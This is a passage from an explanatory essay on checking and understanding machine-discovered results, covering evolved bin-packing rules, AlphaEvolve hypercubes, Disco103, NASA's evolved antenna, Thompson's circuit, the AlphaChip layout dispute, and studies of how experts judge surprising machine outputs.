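where c is the largest amount of free space in any bin. It makes the score negative unless the item fits exactly. Then it subtracts from each bin's score the score of the bin before it in the list, although a bin's neighbour in the list has nothing to do with how well an item fits.

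Herrmann and Pallez couldn't explain this last step from the code, so they compared the rule's choices on 50,000 items with those of worst fit, which picks the emptiest bin in use. The evolved rule usually agreed with worst fit, but it opened a new bin when worst fit would have left less than about 20 units free, a threshold that appears nowhere in the code. This description is approximate, and finding it took the kind of experiments used to study a program whose code is secret.

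*Beyond the Hype* (Sim, Renau and Hart, 2025) tested five evolved rules and five hand-designed ones on 6,064 instances from 12 collections. Best fit came first overall, and the evolved rule with the score table above came second. The Weibull rule came last on every collection. On average it used 113% more bins than a theoretical lower bound, compared with 5.85% more for best fit. But on the kind of instance it had evolved for, with 10,000 items, it used 0.37% more, compared with 4.00% for best fit. *Evolution of Heuristics* (2024) had already found that the Weibull rule did worse than best fit on instances with 1,000 items and bins of 500 units.

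Bad constants don't explain the failure. When Sim and colleagues retuned the constants in the Weibull rule, its average excess over the whole benchmark improved by less than 1%.

FunSearch's original measurements still stand, because its rules do beat best fit on the distributions they evolved for. But the claim that its programs tend to be interpretable fits the score table much better than the Weibull rule. Herrmann and Pallez also dispute that the bin-packing result was a mathematical discovery. They found no earlier work on these distributions, so FunSearch had beaten general-purpose rules on a special case that nobody seems to have tried to optimise. They admit that knowing a better rule existed may have helped them find their own, which needs new thresholds for each distribution. Their criticism doesn't apply to the cap set result, because mathematicians had worked on that problem for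 decades.

### "Decompiling" an evolved program

The mathematician Geordie Williamson describes a more successful case in *AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026), the notes to a public lecture. He and his colleagues wanted to find the largest hypercube in a network of all orderings of the numbers 1 to n, where two orderings are connected if swapping two numbers turns one into the other. A hypercube of dimension d has 2^d corners, one for each way of making d independent yes-or-no choices. Swapping 1 with 2, 3 with 4 and so on gives a hypercube of dimension n/2. When n = 4, this hypercube has dimension 2, but the network also contains one of dimension 4.

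AlphaEvolve searched for Python programs that build such hypercubes, with a score averaged over values of n from 10 to 50. Overnight it found one that did far better than anything the team had. The program seemed to work for every n, but nobody knew why. The mathematicians spent several days "decompiling" it, as Williamson puts it, into a construction that a person could understand.

*Bruhat intervals that are large hypercubes* (Ellenberg, Libedinsky and colleagues, 2026) proves that the pattern works well for general n, and that when n is a power of 2 the dimension grows like n log n, which is the best possible up to a constant factor. It also shows that the hypercube's corners are exactly the "dyadically well-distributed" permutations, which researchers had already studied in numerical integration and mathematical finance. The construction led to a new bound in another area of algebra,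 which was not part of AlphaEvolve's score.

AI models can now do some of this work. Kim, Ryu and Das Gupta (2026), in *A Domain-Specific Harness for End-to-End Automation of Optimization Research*, studied ITEM-f, a method for finding the lowest point of a function by following its slope. Researchers had known its step sizes only as computed numbers. A language model proposed formulas and a proof, which the team checked in Lean. For a function f whose curvature always lies between μ and L, the theorem is

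f(x_N) − f* ≤ 4 · (1 − √(μ/L))^(2N) · (f(x_0) − f*),

where x_0 is the starting point, x_N the point after N steps and f* the lowest value. If L is 100 times μ, the bound shrinks by a factor of 0.81 at each step, and after 50 steps the error is at most about 0.01% of its starting value. A table of computed step sizes could not show that this holds for every N. People still interpreted the result and wrote it up.

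### A learning rule inside a neural network

When a discovered rule is a neural network, reviewers have no branches or formulas to simplify. The web page *disco rl*, which accompanies a Nature paper by Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), describes such a rule for reinforcement learning. People normally write the loss function that a learning agent is trained to reduce. Here a separate network, the meta-network, calculates it, partly from extra predictions that the agent makes and whose meaning nobody fixes in advance. The meta-network started out random. The researchers used it to train many agents in different games and repeatedly adjusted it to make the agents perform better.

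The largest version, Disco103, learned from 103 environments and also performed well in games outside that set. The team found that the extra predictions contained information about large upcoming rewards and how random the agent's future choices would be. This partial explanation does not cover how the rule uses the memory it builds up while training an agent.

In *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, Luo (2026) investigated the memory by interfering with it. One test used Catch, a simple game, with all rewards multiplied by a constant between 1/1,000 and 1,000. On a scale where random play scores 0 and perfect play scores 1, agents scored at least 0.8 at every reward size. When Luo reset the memory to zero after each update, they reached 0.8 only with constants of 1 or more, so the memory helps with small rewards in Catch. In a small version of Breakout, however, agents handled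 every tested reward size even when the memory was reset.

Luo also copied memories between training runs. In runs with rewards of 1/1,000, agents that received a memory from a run with rewards of 1,000 scored 0.53 if the memory could keep changing, but 0.02 if Luo kept restoring the copied values. With a memory from a run at the same scale, they scored 0.90 if it could change and 0.93 if it was restored. The memory evidently contains something specific to the size of the rewards, and the rule can partly correct a memory from a run at the wrong scale.

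In another experiment, Luo reversed the controls in Catch partway through training and found that the discovered rule did not explain Disco103's apparent advantage over DQN, an older human-designed method. Disco103 seemed to adapt much better, but the two methods had different amounts of storage for past experience. With equal storage, DQN did slightly better.

Sometimes researchers can replace a network with a formula. *Symbolic Learning to Optimize* (2022) did this for a learned optimizer and found that its rule was simple, which nobody could have known from the network itself. This let the researchers use a smaller network, which performed better. The method may not work for Disco103, which has a recurrent memory. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) found that formulas scale poorly to recurrent rules and to rules with many inputs.

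### An algorithm extracted from a trained network

In *Discovering a Zeta Map Algorithm on Dyck Paths via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Huang, Jackson and Lee (2026) extracted a complete algorithm from a network by keeping both the network and the problem small. A Dyck path has n steps up and n steps down and never goes below its starting height. The zeta map turns each Dyck path into another one. Mathematicians already knew several ways to calculate it, so the researchers could check every answer.

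The researchers trained a transformer with about 340,000 parameters on paths with n = 13, and it became almost perfectly accurate. They then examined which input steps it used while writing its answer, and found that it began with the highest parts of the path and ignored the upward steps. To test whether this pattern mattered, they blocked the part of the network that writes the answer from accessing any upward step, and accuracy barely fell. They could also recover the height at each position from the network's internal numbers with 84% accuracy.

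These clues suggested an algorithm that works through the path by height. The published version sends "agents" outwards from each peak, but it amounts to recording the height after each step and then reading off the steps one height at a time. It starts at the greatest height and works down, reading the steps that end at each height from right to left. For the path up, up, down, up, down, down, the heights are 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 0. The steps read off at height 2 are up, up; at height 1, down, down, up; and at height 0, down. The output is up, up, down, down, up, down.

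Huang and colleagues proved that their algorithm gives the zeta map for every n, apart from a convention about reading the path backwards. The proof does not apply to the network, which seems to use only a fuzzy version of the algorithm. Even small networks trained from different random seeds may learn different methods, and larger ones may use methods that are much harder to extract.

### Whether anyone needs to understand the result

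Williamson writes that proof and understanding have been separating for fifty years. The proof of the four colour theorem relied on a computer to check thousands of cases, and a later proof about Pythagorean triples takes up 200 terabytes. Nobody can read such a proof, but the theorem is still true. Williamson quotes the mathematician William Thurston, who thought the controversy over the four colour theorem had little to do with doubts about its correctness and arose because people wanted to understand the proof as well as know the result. Williamson expects AI to produce many more proofs without understanding, and wants mathematicians to change what they reward.

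Reviewers can trust a proof without an explanation if someone has checked both the proof and its statement. The 512 points would still be a cap set even if the program that found them were unreadable. There is also a practical argument for accepting a well-measured artifact that nobody understands. Google used Lion in its advertising system before anyone had a theory of it. Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *ResearchEVO* that scientists who must explain everything as they go will choose experiments that are easy to explain, and may miss the most important discoveries.

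But measurements cover only the conditions of the test, and a program whose success is unexplained can do badly under others, as the Weibull rule did. Disco103 has had mixed results in a new setting. Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, used it to train agents alongside partners that were also learning. In short training runs on a navigation task, the team's score rose by 1.07 points, but the partner's learning had hidden a decline in the agent, which did 0.12 points worse with its original, untrained partner than it had before training. In a cooking game with unfamiliar partners, Disco103's agents scored 10.0, while agents trained with a standard method called MAPPO scored 3.0, down from 18.5 with the partners they had trained with. Nobody could have predicted either result from Disco103's scores in single-player games.

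More testing can partly make up for not understanding why a program works. Sim and colleagues used a broad benchmark to expose the Weibull rule's failure without first explaining how the rule works. This approach works only when people can get examples of the new conditions before they rely on the program.

An explanation also needs testing, because a plausible one can be wrong, as it was about Disco103 and the reversed controls. Zhao, Wen and colleagues' system evolves an algorithm and then writes a paper explaining it. The system runs experiments and checks that every cited work is in its database. This prevents invented references, but a paper can cite real work and still give the wrong reason for a result. A better test is to predict a failure from the explanation and see whether it happens. Herrmann and Pallez's account of the score table passes this test, since it implies that the rule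 should do worse than best fit when there are few items, and the rule does. Anyone using the rule in a warehouse can start by finding out how many items to expect and how small they are.

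## Checking physical designs by building them

Anyone with a computer can rerun a bin-packing rule on new items, but testing a physical design takes longer and costs more. Searches for antennas, circuits and chip layouts therefore usually score candidates in simulation, and people build only the winners. Each stage of checking can miss something:

- *Simulation* leaves out some of the physics to save time. The search then favours designs that the simulator overrates, just as software searches favour programs that exploit their evaluator.
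- *Fabrication* shows that someone can make the design, but one good specimen doesn't show that the next will also work.
- *Measurement* covers the conditions in the laboratory that day. A circuit that works at 20°C may fail at 40°C.

### NASA's evolved antenna

In March 2006 NASA launched the three small satellites of its Space Technology 5 (ST5) mission. Each carried a computer-designed antenna that SpaceNews had compared to a bent paperclip.

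The NASA team used two evolutionary algorithms. According to Hornby, Lohn and Linden, one described an antenna as a list of numbers and the other as a tree of construction steps, such as "extend the wire by this much" and "turn by this angle". A simulator calculated how strongly each antenna would radiate in the required directions and how much power it would reflect back into the transmitter.

The satellites transmitted at about 8.5 gigahertz, where the wavelength is 3.5 centimetres. A wire that is one millimetre too long shifts the wave by about 10 degrees, so a design that works only with perfect dimensions is useless. The team therefore simulated each candidate several times with small random changes to its shape and counted only the worst score, which penalised designs that a slight bending error would ruin.

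The team built and tested the best antenna from each algorithm. They compared both with a conventional antenna from the mission's contractor, which Lohn, Hornby and colleagues describe as a quadrifilar helix (four wires wound in a spiral). Hornby and colleagues report that both evolved antennas outperformed the conventional one, although another of the team's papers calls the performance comparable.

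Then NASA changed the satellites' orbit, so the antenna had to cover different directions. *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas* reports that the first antennas were already in flight-qualification testing. The team adjusted the scoring and evolved a new design, which passed its tests and flew.

The flight showed that the antenna survived launch and worked in space, but not that it was better than the helix. That comparison relies on ground measurements. Victor Sank, who led communications for the mission, told Microwave Journal that he would have specified evolved antennas for all six positions on the satellites if he had known about them earlier.

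Nobody had to understand the bends in the wire to reach this conclusion, because physicists can accurately simulate radio waves around a metal wire and engineers can measure an antenna's signal in every direction that matters.

### Thompson's circuit

In 1996 Adrian Thompson at the University of Sussex used a search algorithm to look for a circuit that could tell a 1 kilohertz tone from a 10 kilohertz one, testing candidates on a physical chip instead of in a simulator. The chip was reconfigurable, so its cells could be set to different logic functions and connections. The algorithm loaded each candidate onto a 10 × 10 block of cells in one corner of the chip, played the tones and scored the output.

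Thompson gave the circuit no clock, which an engineer would normally include to time each cycle of the tone. The chip's cells react within nanoseconds, tens of thousands of times faster than the tones vary, so it was hard to see how so few of them could tell the tones apart. After several thousand generations, the circuit did so almost perfectly.

Thompson then held the output of one cell after another at a constant value to find out which cells mattered. Most made no difference. But the circuit worked less well when he did this to a few cells that had no connection through which they could affect the circuit's output. These cells probably influenced their neighbours through the power supply or through stray electromagnetic effects, which designers of digital circuits try to suppress.

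The circuit worked over a range of about 10°C, roughly the range the laboratory had gone through during the search. It did worse when Thompson moved it to another part of the same chip. The measurements were correct, but they covered only one part of the chip and one range of temperatures, and the search had fitted the circuit to both. A simulator of ideal logic gates would have prevented this, because it has no stray effects for the search to exploit.

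Thompson later remedied this by including the variation in the search. He scored each candidate on several chips at different temperatures, which produced circuits that worked on all of them. The ST5 team made random changes to the wire for the same purpose.

A design can also depend on the laboratory where it was developed. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal. Some of their circuits instead worked as radio receivers and picked up the signal from nearby computers. Dharna and colleagues warn that a search can exploit wiring, ambient signals and laboratory conditions. A reviewer can remove many of these influences at once by moving the device to another building.

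### Radio chips from Princeton

Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton University and their collaborators published a method for designing high-frequency radio chips in December 2024. On such chips, the shape of the metal determines how signals travel. Engineers usually start from familiar shapes and adjust their dimensions. The new method divides the surface into small squares and chooses which ones to fill with metal. Even a 16 × 16 grid allows 2^256 patterns, about 10^77, and the selected designs look like random blots.

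Simulating the electromagnetic field for every candidate would take too long, so the team trained a neural network to predict the simulator's result. The network's predictions are approximate, and so is the simulation. Fully simulating the winning design can reveal errors in the network's prediction, but finding errors in the simulation requires measuring a real chip.

The group built and measured some of its circuits, and they worked. Sengupta said that people cannot really understand the circuits' shapes, but that these shapes can perform better than conventional ones. He also warned that the system produces some faulty layouts, which human designers still have to catch. The measurements are good evidence for the particular designs tested, but little evidence of how often new designs will work.

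### Machine-designed physics experiments

Gravitational-wave detectors measure tiny distortions of space by comparing laser beams that travel along arms several kilometres long. In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2023; journal version 2025), Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari searched for better arrangements of lasers and mirrors and published 50 designs that beat the best human plans in simulation.

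Adhikari told Quanta Magazine that people could not understand the first outputs, which looked messy and had no symmetry. The physicists simplified them and took months to understand one of the tricks. The program had added a ring, kilometres long, in which light circulates before it reaches the sensor. The ring appeared to use an idea for reducing quantum noise that Russian physicists had described decades earlier but nobody had tried in an experiment.

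These detectors exist only in simulation. A calculation of the light's path can show that a layout would be sensitive, but engineers would also have to hold every mirror in position while the ground shakes. A full-sized test would be expensive, so an explanation of what the ring does is especially useful. It lets physicists try the principle on a laboratory bench first.

In 2020 a group in Vienna that included Krenn and Zeilinger tested the mechanism behind the ten-dimensional entangled state that Krenn had taken for a bug. They built a source of entangled photons that relies on the same ambiguity about where the photons came from, used it to produce three-dimensional entanglement, and showed how to add more dimensions. Their source used single pairs of photons, so it confirmed the mechanism but did not reproduce MELVIN's exact set-up. In 2024 a group in Nanjing used the same principle to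 entangle photons from independent sources.

### How Google's method lays out a chip

Building a design is a much better test of whether it works than of whether it beats the alternatives. This has been the difficulty in a long dispute over Google's chip layouts.

A modern chip contains large blocks called macros, such as memory arrays, and up to millions of small standard cells. Engineers must place the macros without overlap and leave suitable space for the cells and wires. In *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021) said this takes engineers months of intense effort. They reported a reinforcement-learning method that took less than six hours and produced layouts as good as or better than human ones on all key measures. Google later named it AlphaChip.

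The method works as follows:

1. It divides the chip's surface into a grid and groups the standard cells into clusters.
2. A neural network places the macros one at a time, each at the centre of a grid cell.
3. A simpler program places the clusters by treating the connections as springs.
4. The software calculates a proxy cost, and the network learns to make it lower.
5. Commercial software places the individual cells and routes the wires.

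In later tests by outsiders, the proxy cost was

cost = wirelength + ½ · density + ½ · congestion,

where density measures crowding by components and congestion measures crowding by wires. For each set of connected points, the software estimates the wirelength as the width plus the height of the smallest rectangle around them. Points at (0, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 4), for instance, need about 3 + 4 = 7 units of wire.

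Google could also pre-train the network on other chip designs, so that it did not have to learn each new one from scratch. For the main results, Google pre-trained the network on 20 blocks of its TPU chips and tested the method on five.

### Why engineers doubted the layouts

AlphaChip scattered macros that human designers often line up in rows near the edges of the chip. In *Superhuman floorplans for microchips*, a commentary published with the paper, Andrew Kahng of the University of California, San Diego, called AlphaChip's solutions "very different" from those of trained experts. He was impressed and urged others to replicate the work, but he later retracted the commentary.

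Igor Markov, a specialist in chip layout, gave technical reasons to doubt Google's AlphaChip in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (2024). AlphaChip places macros one at a time, which is among the simplest known approaches, while other methods keep moving them until the whole layout improves. Its coarse grid can push small macros apart and lengthen the wires between them. On one public test design, AlphaChip's layout needed 60% more wire than the layout produced by RePlAce, an academic program. The proxy cost also does not include timing, although Google claimed better timing.

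Markov also criticised Google's comparisons of AlphaChip with RePlAce and with simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s that makes random changes and accepts fewer harmful ones as it goes on. He argued that Google had used a weak version of annealing and had run RePlAce in a way its developers never intended. Some Google researchers had reached similar conclusions in an internal paper, *Stronger Baselines*, which the company declined to publish.

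In *That Chip Has Sailed*, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) replied that an independent committee at Google had found the internal paper's claims unsupported by its experiments. They also pointed out that Markov had co-written that paper and worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software, and had disclosed neither fact in his article. The experiments matter more than anyone's verdict on them, because Kahng also had a stake, as a developer of RePlAce, and Goldie and colleagues were defending their own method.

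### What outsiders found

In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the missing parts of Google's published code and tested it on public designs. Annealing, human experts and commercial software mostly did better than Google's method. Goldie and colleagues objected that the study had not run the method as they had described it.

The San Diego group then repeated the work in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, which a journal accepted in December 2025. The table lists Google's main objections and the group's answers.

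| Google's objection | Answer in the second study | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| No pre-training | Used the pre-trained model that Google released in 2024 | Its training data are private |
| 26 processes gathering experience instead of 512, and 8 GPUs instead of 16 | 256 processes, 8 GPUs and longer runs | Google's full set-up |
| Training stopped too early | Doubled the training and retried failed runs | Some runs still failed |
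| Old 45 nm and 12 nm chip processes | Added 7 nm designs | TPU blocks are private |
| Commercial software newer than AlphaChip | Tested versions from before the paper, with similar results | Google's own comparisons are private |

On computing power, the group cited a follow-up paper by Google's researchers, which recommended the 8-GPU set-up and said more processes speed up the gathering of experience. Using fewer processes should therefore slow training without making the layouts worse. On Google's one public test design, the Ariane processor, the group reached a proxy cost of 0.761. Google's own published run works out at 0.787, so the group had evidently run the method properly. Annealing reached a lower proxy cost than either, at 0.750.

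The next table gives results for another processor, BlackParrot, in the 45 nm process. "Late signals" is the total time by which signals miss their deadlines. In the computing column, one GPU counts as ten CPUs.

| Method | Proxy cost | Wire (metres) | Late signals (ns) | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip from scratch | 1.057 | 47.8 | 1,203 | 19,068 |
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 0.970 | 33.2 | 1,487 | 21,507 |
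| Annealing | 0.878 | 28.9 | 3,013 | 896 |
| RePlAce | 1.151 | 26.9 | 868 | 0.3 |
| Commercial software | 1.024 | 23.1 | 356 | 2.6 |
| Human expert | 1.263 | 25.9 | 322 | – |

Pre-training cut the wirelength by 31%, so Google was right that leaving it out could matter. It also let the method handle an enlarged version of Ariane with 532 macros, on which training from scratch failed. But pre-trained AlphaChip still used more wire than every other method in the table except AlphaChip without pre-training. At the cloud prices the group quotes, the pre-trained AlphaChip run would cost about $2,100 and the annealing run about $36.

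The results were less one-sided across all nine combinations of design and chip process. Annealing needed less wire than pre-trained AlphaChip in seven of them, but AlphaChip had fewer late signals in most. Human experts did better than AlphaChip in five of the six cases with larger designs.

### A misleading score

Among the BlackParrot layouts in the table, the human one has the worst proxy cost but the best timing, while the one produced by annealing has the best proxy cost but the worst timing. A search that minimised proxy cost perfectly could therefore produce a poor chip.

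Cheng and colleagues compared proxy cost with timing and wirelength on 30 AlphaChip layouts of Ariane in a 7 nm process. The Kendall correlation between proxy cost and late signals was 0.09, so the layout with the lower cost had better timing in only about 55% of pairs. The correlation with wirelength was 0.40, so the layout with the lower cost had shorter wires in about 70% of pairs.

Goldie and colleagues had objected to an earlier version of this test because it covered one old design and included only layouts with good proxy scores, which left out most of the study's own results. They added that proxy scores in machine learning are often only weakly related to the real goal. Restricting the range of scores can lower a correlation, and the new test also leaves out layouts with poor scores. But a search has to choose among its best candidates, so a score that can't rank them is a weakness.

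Timing also varies a lot by chance. The group trained AlphaChip on Ariane three times with the same random seed, and signals were late by a total of 164, 228 and 355 nanoseconds. Nine AlphaChip runs from scratch averaged 160 nanoseconds, while ten annealing runs averaged 94. The difference is about twice its standard error, which is fair evidence that annealing does better on this design. The five TPU blocks in Google's main results are a small sample for such a noisy measure.

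Further tests did not support one of the critics' objections. The paper had not disclosed that Google's software used starting positions from a commercial tool when it grouped the cells. The 2023 study found that using these positions shortened the wires by up to 10%, and Markov treated the omission as serious. Google replied that removing the positions made no difference on a TPU block. The second San Diego study, using newer code, also found no benefit from them.

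### Production chips and private data

Google's strongest evidence for AlphaChip is that it uses the layouts in its own chips. Goldie and colleagues list 10 AlphaChip layouts in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p and 25 in the later Trillium. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* calls them superhuman. Markov suggested that Google might be using an inferior in-house method on blocks that don't limit a chip's speed. Goldie and colleagues answered that the company would not risk a multi-billion-dollar project to support a research paper. They said they took a long time to win the TPU team's trust, even after AlphaChip was beating human experts on the measurements.

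Working chips prove that the layouts were good enough to manufacture, but they can't show that another method would have done worse, because Google doesn't manufacture the same TPU with competing layouts.

In May 2020, Google ran a blind study in which engineers ranked unlabelled layouts of 20 TPU blocks by their final measurements, and a panel of seven experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one commercial program on 13 blocks, lost on 4 and tied on 3. It beat another on 15, lost on 1 and tied on 4. If the methods were equally good, a result as lopsided as 13 to 4 would occur about once in 20 such studies, and one as lopsided as 15 to 1 about once in 2,000. This is good evidence that AlphaChip did better on those blocks, given how Google ran the programs. But Google has not published the layouts, and it says that software licences prevent it from naming the competitors.

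The public tests and the blind study can both be right. AlphaChip may work well on TPU blocks, especially if it trains on similar ones, but badly on other designs. Outsiders can't test this without the blocks. They also can't check whether the released model trained on designs that resemble the test cases, because Google hasn't released the model's training data.

The critics' data also had gaps. Goldie and colleagues said they asked more than ten times for the files behind the 2023 results and did not get them. Some of those designs used a manufacturer's private process, so the critics could publish only relative figures. The critics have since released their code, scripts and data, and other researchers have reproduced their annealing results.

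Communications of the ACM asked Google for results on public benchmarks and received none. Patrick Madden of Binghamton University, who has tracked such benchmarks for more than 20 years, told the magazine that every company has secrets and can run what it likes in private, but all of them can compare results on the public designs. Google replies that the available public designs use older manufacturing processes, which behave differently from those used for its chips.

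### Where the dispute stands in 2026

*Nature* investigated the paper after publication. It added an editor's note in September 2023 and removed the note a year later, when it published an addendum from the researchers. Goldie and colleagues say the journal found that little needed correcting. Markov says the addendum left the main concerns unanswered. The dispute has also included allegations of misconduct, which Goldie and colleagues deny.

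On public designs, the evidence now favours the critics. As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no published outside reproduction of the original claims. Public evidence does not settle whether AlphaChip beat the alternatives on TPUs. A neutral group could answer that by repeating the 2020 blind study on the same blocks with current software, equal computing budgets and several runs of each method.

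*RSI 的新闭环* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that investors have nonetheless valued Ricursive, a company founded by the AlphaChip team, at $4 billion. It also notes that most real chip designs stay inside the companies that made them.

Researchers are still looking for a better way to score chip layouts. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) describes the effect of wirelength, power delivery and other layout factors on the finished chip as an open problem. It proposes learning the score from layouts by human experts, who may consider factors that nobody has written into a formula.

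## How well people judge machine-found results

Experts can over-trust a machine by accepting a flawed result, or over-reject by turning down a sound one. Andrew Kahng praised Google's chip layouts in *Nature* in 2021 and later retracted his commentary. Mario Krenn thought a correct design for a quantum experiment was a bug. We can't tell from stories like these how often either error happens.

To measure how well people judge machine-found results, researchers would have to give reviewers a mixture of machine discoveries already known to be sound or flawed and record which ones they accept. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment. Related studies have tested whether people can use what a machine has learned, whether experts still like an idea after somebody has tried it, and whether programmers accept code that passes its tests.

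### What surprise is worth as evidence

Suppose a search returns 100 high-scoring results, of which 60 are sound and 40 are flawed. Suppose also that 20% of the sound results and 70% of the flawed ones surprise an expert. (These numbers, like the others in this example, are invented.) Then 12 sound results and 28 flawed ones are surprising. Bayes' rule divides the sound ones by the total:

P(sound | surprising) = 12 / (12 + 28) = 30%.

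An unsurprising result has a 48 / (48 + 12) = 80% chance of being sound, so surprise is a good reason for suspicion. But an expert who rejected every surprising result would discard 12 of the 60 sound ones, probably including the most informative ones.

Suppose a reviewer examines 1,000 surprising results and accepts 90% of the sound ones and 30% of the flawed ones. The accepted results then go through a held-out test, and 95% of the sound ones and 20% of the flawed ones pass.

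| Stage | Sound | Flawed | Share that is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| All surprising results | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| Accepted by the reviewer | 270 | 210 | 56% |
| Accepted, and passed the test | 257 | 42 | 86% |

The reviewer judges 760 of the 1,000 results correctly, yet 44% of the accepted ones are flawed because so many of the 1,000 were flawed. The test alone would do better. It would pass 285 sound results and 140 flawed ones, so 33% of those passing would be flawed.

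The 86% depends on the test's errors being independent of the reviewer's, so that the test catches the same share of flawed results whether the reviewer accepted or rejected them. In the worst case, all 140 flawed results that can pass the test are among the 210 that the reviewer accepted, and the share of sound results falls to 65%. The reviewer and the test could both miss the same flaw, for example, in a GPU kernel with special code for powers of two if neither tries any other size.

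The share of a program's results that are sound matters just as much. If that share is 95%, and sound and flawed results each surprise reviewers as often as before, a surprising result is still 84% likely to be sound. A reviewer therefore needs to know the search's track record as well as how odd its latest result looks.

### Move 37 and other first impressions

In March 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the board game Go against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. On move 37 of the second game it played a "shoulder hit", a stone placed diagonally next to an opponent's stone. Players learn to make this move on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo made it on the fifth. David Silver of DeepMind, whose recollections Dharna and colleagues reprint, says that Go players were so shocked that they thought the person placing AlphaGo's stones might have made a mistake.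 Lucas Baker was explaining the match to colleagues in DeepMind's London office and stopped when he saw the move. They spent the next hour or two unsure of AlphaGo's strategy.

AlphaGo won the game, and Silver says the move is now part of Go knowledge. The win alone was weak evidence that the move was good, because a stronger player can win despite a mistake.

*Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that AlphaGo had calculated a 1 in 10,000 probability that a human would play this move. That number measures only how unusual the move was. To judge how likely it was to be bad, the spectators would have needed to know how often AlphaGo's unusual moves turned out well, but they had seen it play very little.

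Poker professionals faced the same difficulty in 2017, when they lost to the program Libratus. With $100 in the pot, a person might bet between $25 and $100, while Libratus sometimes bet around $10,000. Noam Brown, who led the team that built it, recalls in the collection by Dharna and colleagues that many top players had long ignored such "overbets" because they associated them with bad players. That was sensible against the opponents they had met before. The professionals received a daily log of every hand Libratus had held, and still lost. Large overbets have since become much more popular in high-stakes games.

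Garry Kasparov recognised the quality of the chess computer Deep Blue's play in the second game of their 1997 match, but he wrongly believed that a machine had not produced it. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* recounts that he accused IBM's team of cheating and stood by the accusation for nearly 20 years.

People remember these cases because the machines were right, so we can't use them to estimate how often experts are wrong to object. AlphaGo lost the fourth game of the same match after playing several moves that looked like mistakes and turned out to be mistakes.

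An expert can also accept that a strategy works and still decline to use it. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player of the board game Diplomacy, told Dharna and colleagues about an opening by Meta's program Diplodocus that builds up Germany's navy and leaves the country's western border weak. Zijlstra suspects that copying it would improve his average result, but he hates throwing away a game he would otherwise have done well in. The program maximised its expected score, while Zijlstra also wants consistent results. Someone reviewing a scheduling rule might reject it because its results are too inconsistent, even if its average is better, and this would not be over-rejection.

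People can more easily over-trust machine-found results outside games, where often no final score exposes a mistake. Researchers reported that A-Lab, a robotic laboratory, had made dozens of inorganic compounds. Ding and colleagues note that later scrutiny of how the compounds were identified showed how much such a success depends on reliably measuring what is in the sample.

### Teaching people what a program has learned

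In 1988 the AI researcher Donald Michie proposed three standards for machine learning. A weak learner makes better predictions as it receives more data. A strong learner also expresses what it has learned in symbols, such as rules. An ultra-strong learner also teaches people what it has learned, so that they perform better than they would by studying the data alone. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that the ultra-strong standard should be a central goal for AI systems that do science.

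Researchers can measure it by giving one group examples and another group examples with the machine's explanation. They then test both groups on new cases and calculate

explanatory effect = average score with explanation − average score without it.

A negative result means that the explanation did harm.

Stephen Muggleton and colleagues published the first successful demonstration in 2018. They disguised the family relation "grandparent" as a chemistry problem about invented substances. One substance had to be linked to a second, and the second to a third. Each link could be one of two kinds, so a full definition took four rules. The participants were 43 cognitive science students who already knew some logic programming.

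Of the 22 students who first saw only examples, one worked out the rules. The other 21 averaged 1.8 out of 7 on questions about new cases. They then read the rules that the program Metagol had learned, and their average rose to 5.2. Practice might explain some of this rise, but another 21 students who received the rules at the start averaged 4.3, which was not significantly lower than 5.2.

People can therefore use a rule that they could not have found. This is encouraging because reviewers often have to do the same. But the students had correct rules and no reason to doubt them, so the experiment did not test whether they would have noticed a wrong one. The researchers could also score every answer because they knew the true relation, and a reviewer of a new discovery usually doesn't know it.

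Even correct explanations can do harm. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, disguised noughts and crosses as a game about capturing islands. In their terms, a player has a pair when two of the three places in a line are theirs and the last one is empty. A program had learned how to win from different positions:

- To win in one move, complete a line.
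- To win in two, make a move that gives you two pairs and your opponent none. The opponent can block only one.
- To win in three, make a move that gives you one pair. After your opponent blocks it, you must be able to make the two-pair move.

The main analysis covered 58 people from an online work platform who had done neither very well nor very badly at the start. All practised on nine positions and saw the right answers, and half also received explanations based on the program's rules. The group with explanations then did better than the other group on two-move wins (p = 0.028). The explanations made no clear difference on one-move wins. People who received explanations did worse on three-move wins afterwards than before (p = 0.005).

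The researchers explain this with a "cognitive window", meaning that an explanation has to be short enough to learn and take less effort to use than solving the problem directly. Anyone can see how to complete a line, so the one-move rule saves no effort. The three-move rule takes seven clauses when written out in full. From participants' written descriptions of their strategies, the people from the platform seemed to have learned about two clauses, and a group of students about four.

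The evidence for this theory is limited. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses showed no consistent effect, and the analysis of the students' scores included only nine people. Reviewers also have more time than these participants and can write things down, so they can handle more than four clauses. The study does show, however, that a true explanation can leave its reader worse off.

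In a later experiment, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022) taught people to sort fruit by weight with a balance scale (*Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*). Merge sort, an efficient sorting method, repeatedly combines two lists that are already in order. Some participants learned to combine lists before they learned to sort, and others learned to sort first. In each group, half received explanations of the combining step based on rules a program had learned.

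The researchers recruited 124 people and analysed the 79 whose scores on a reasoning test were close to the average. Those who first learned to combine lists were significantly better at sorting (p = 0.001). The explanations had no significant effect on either task.

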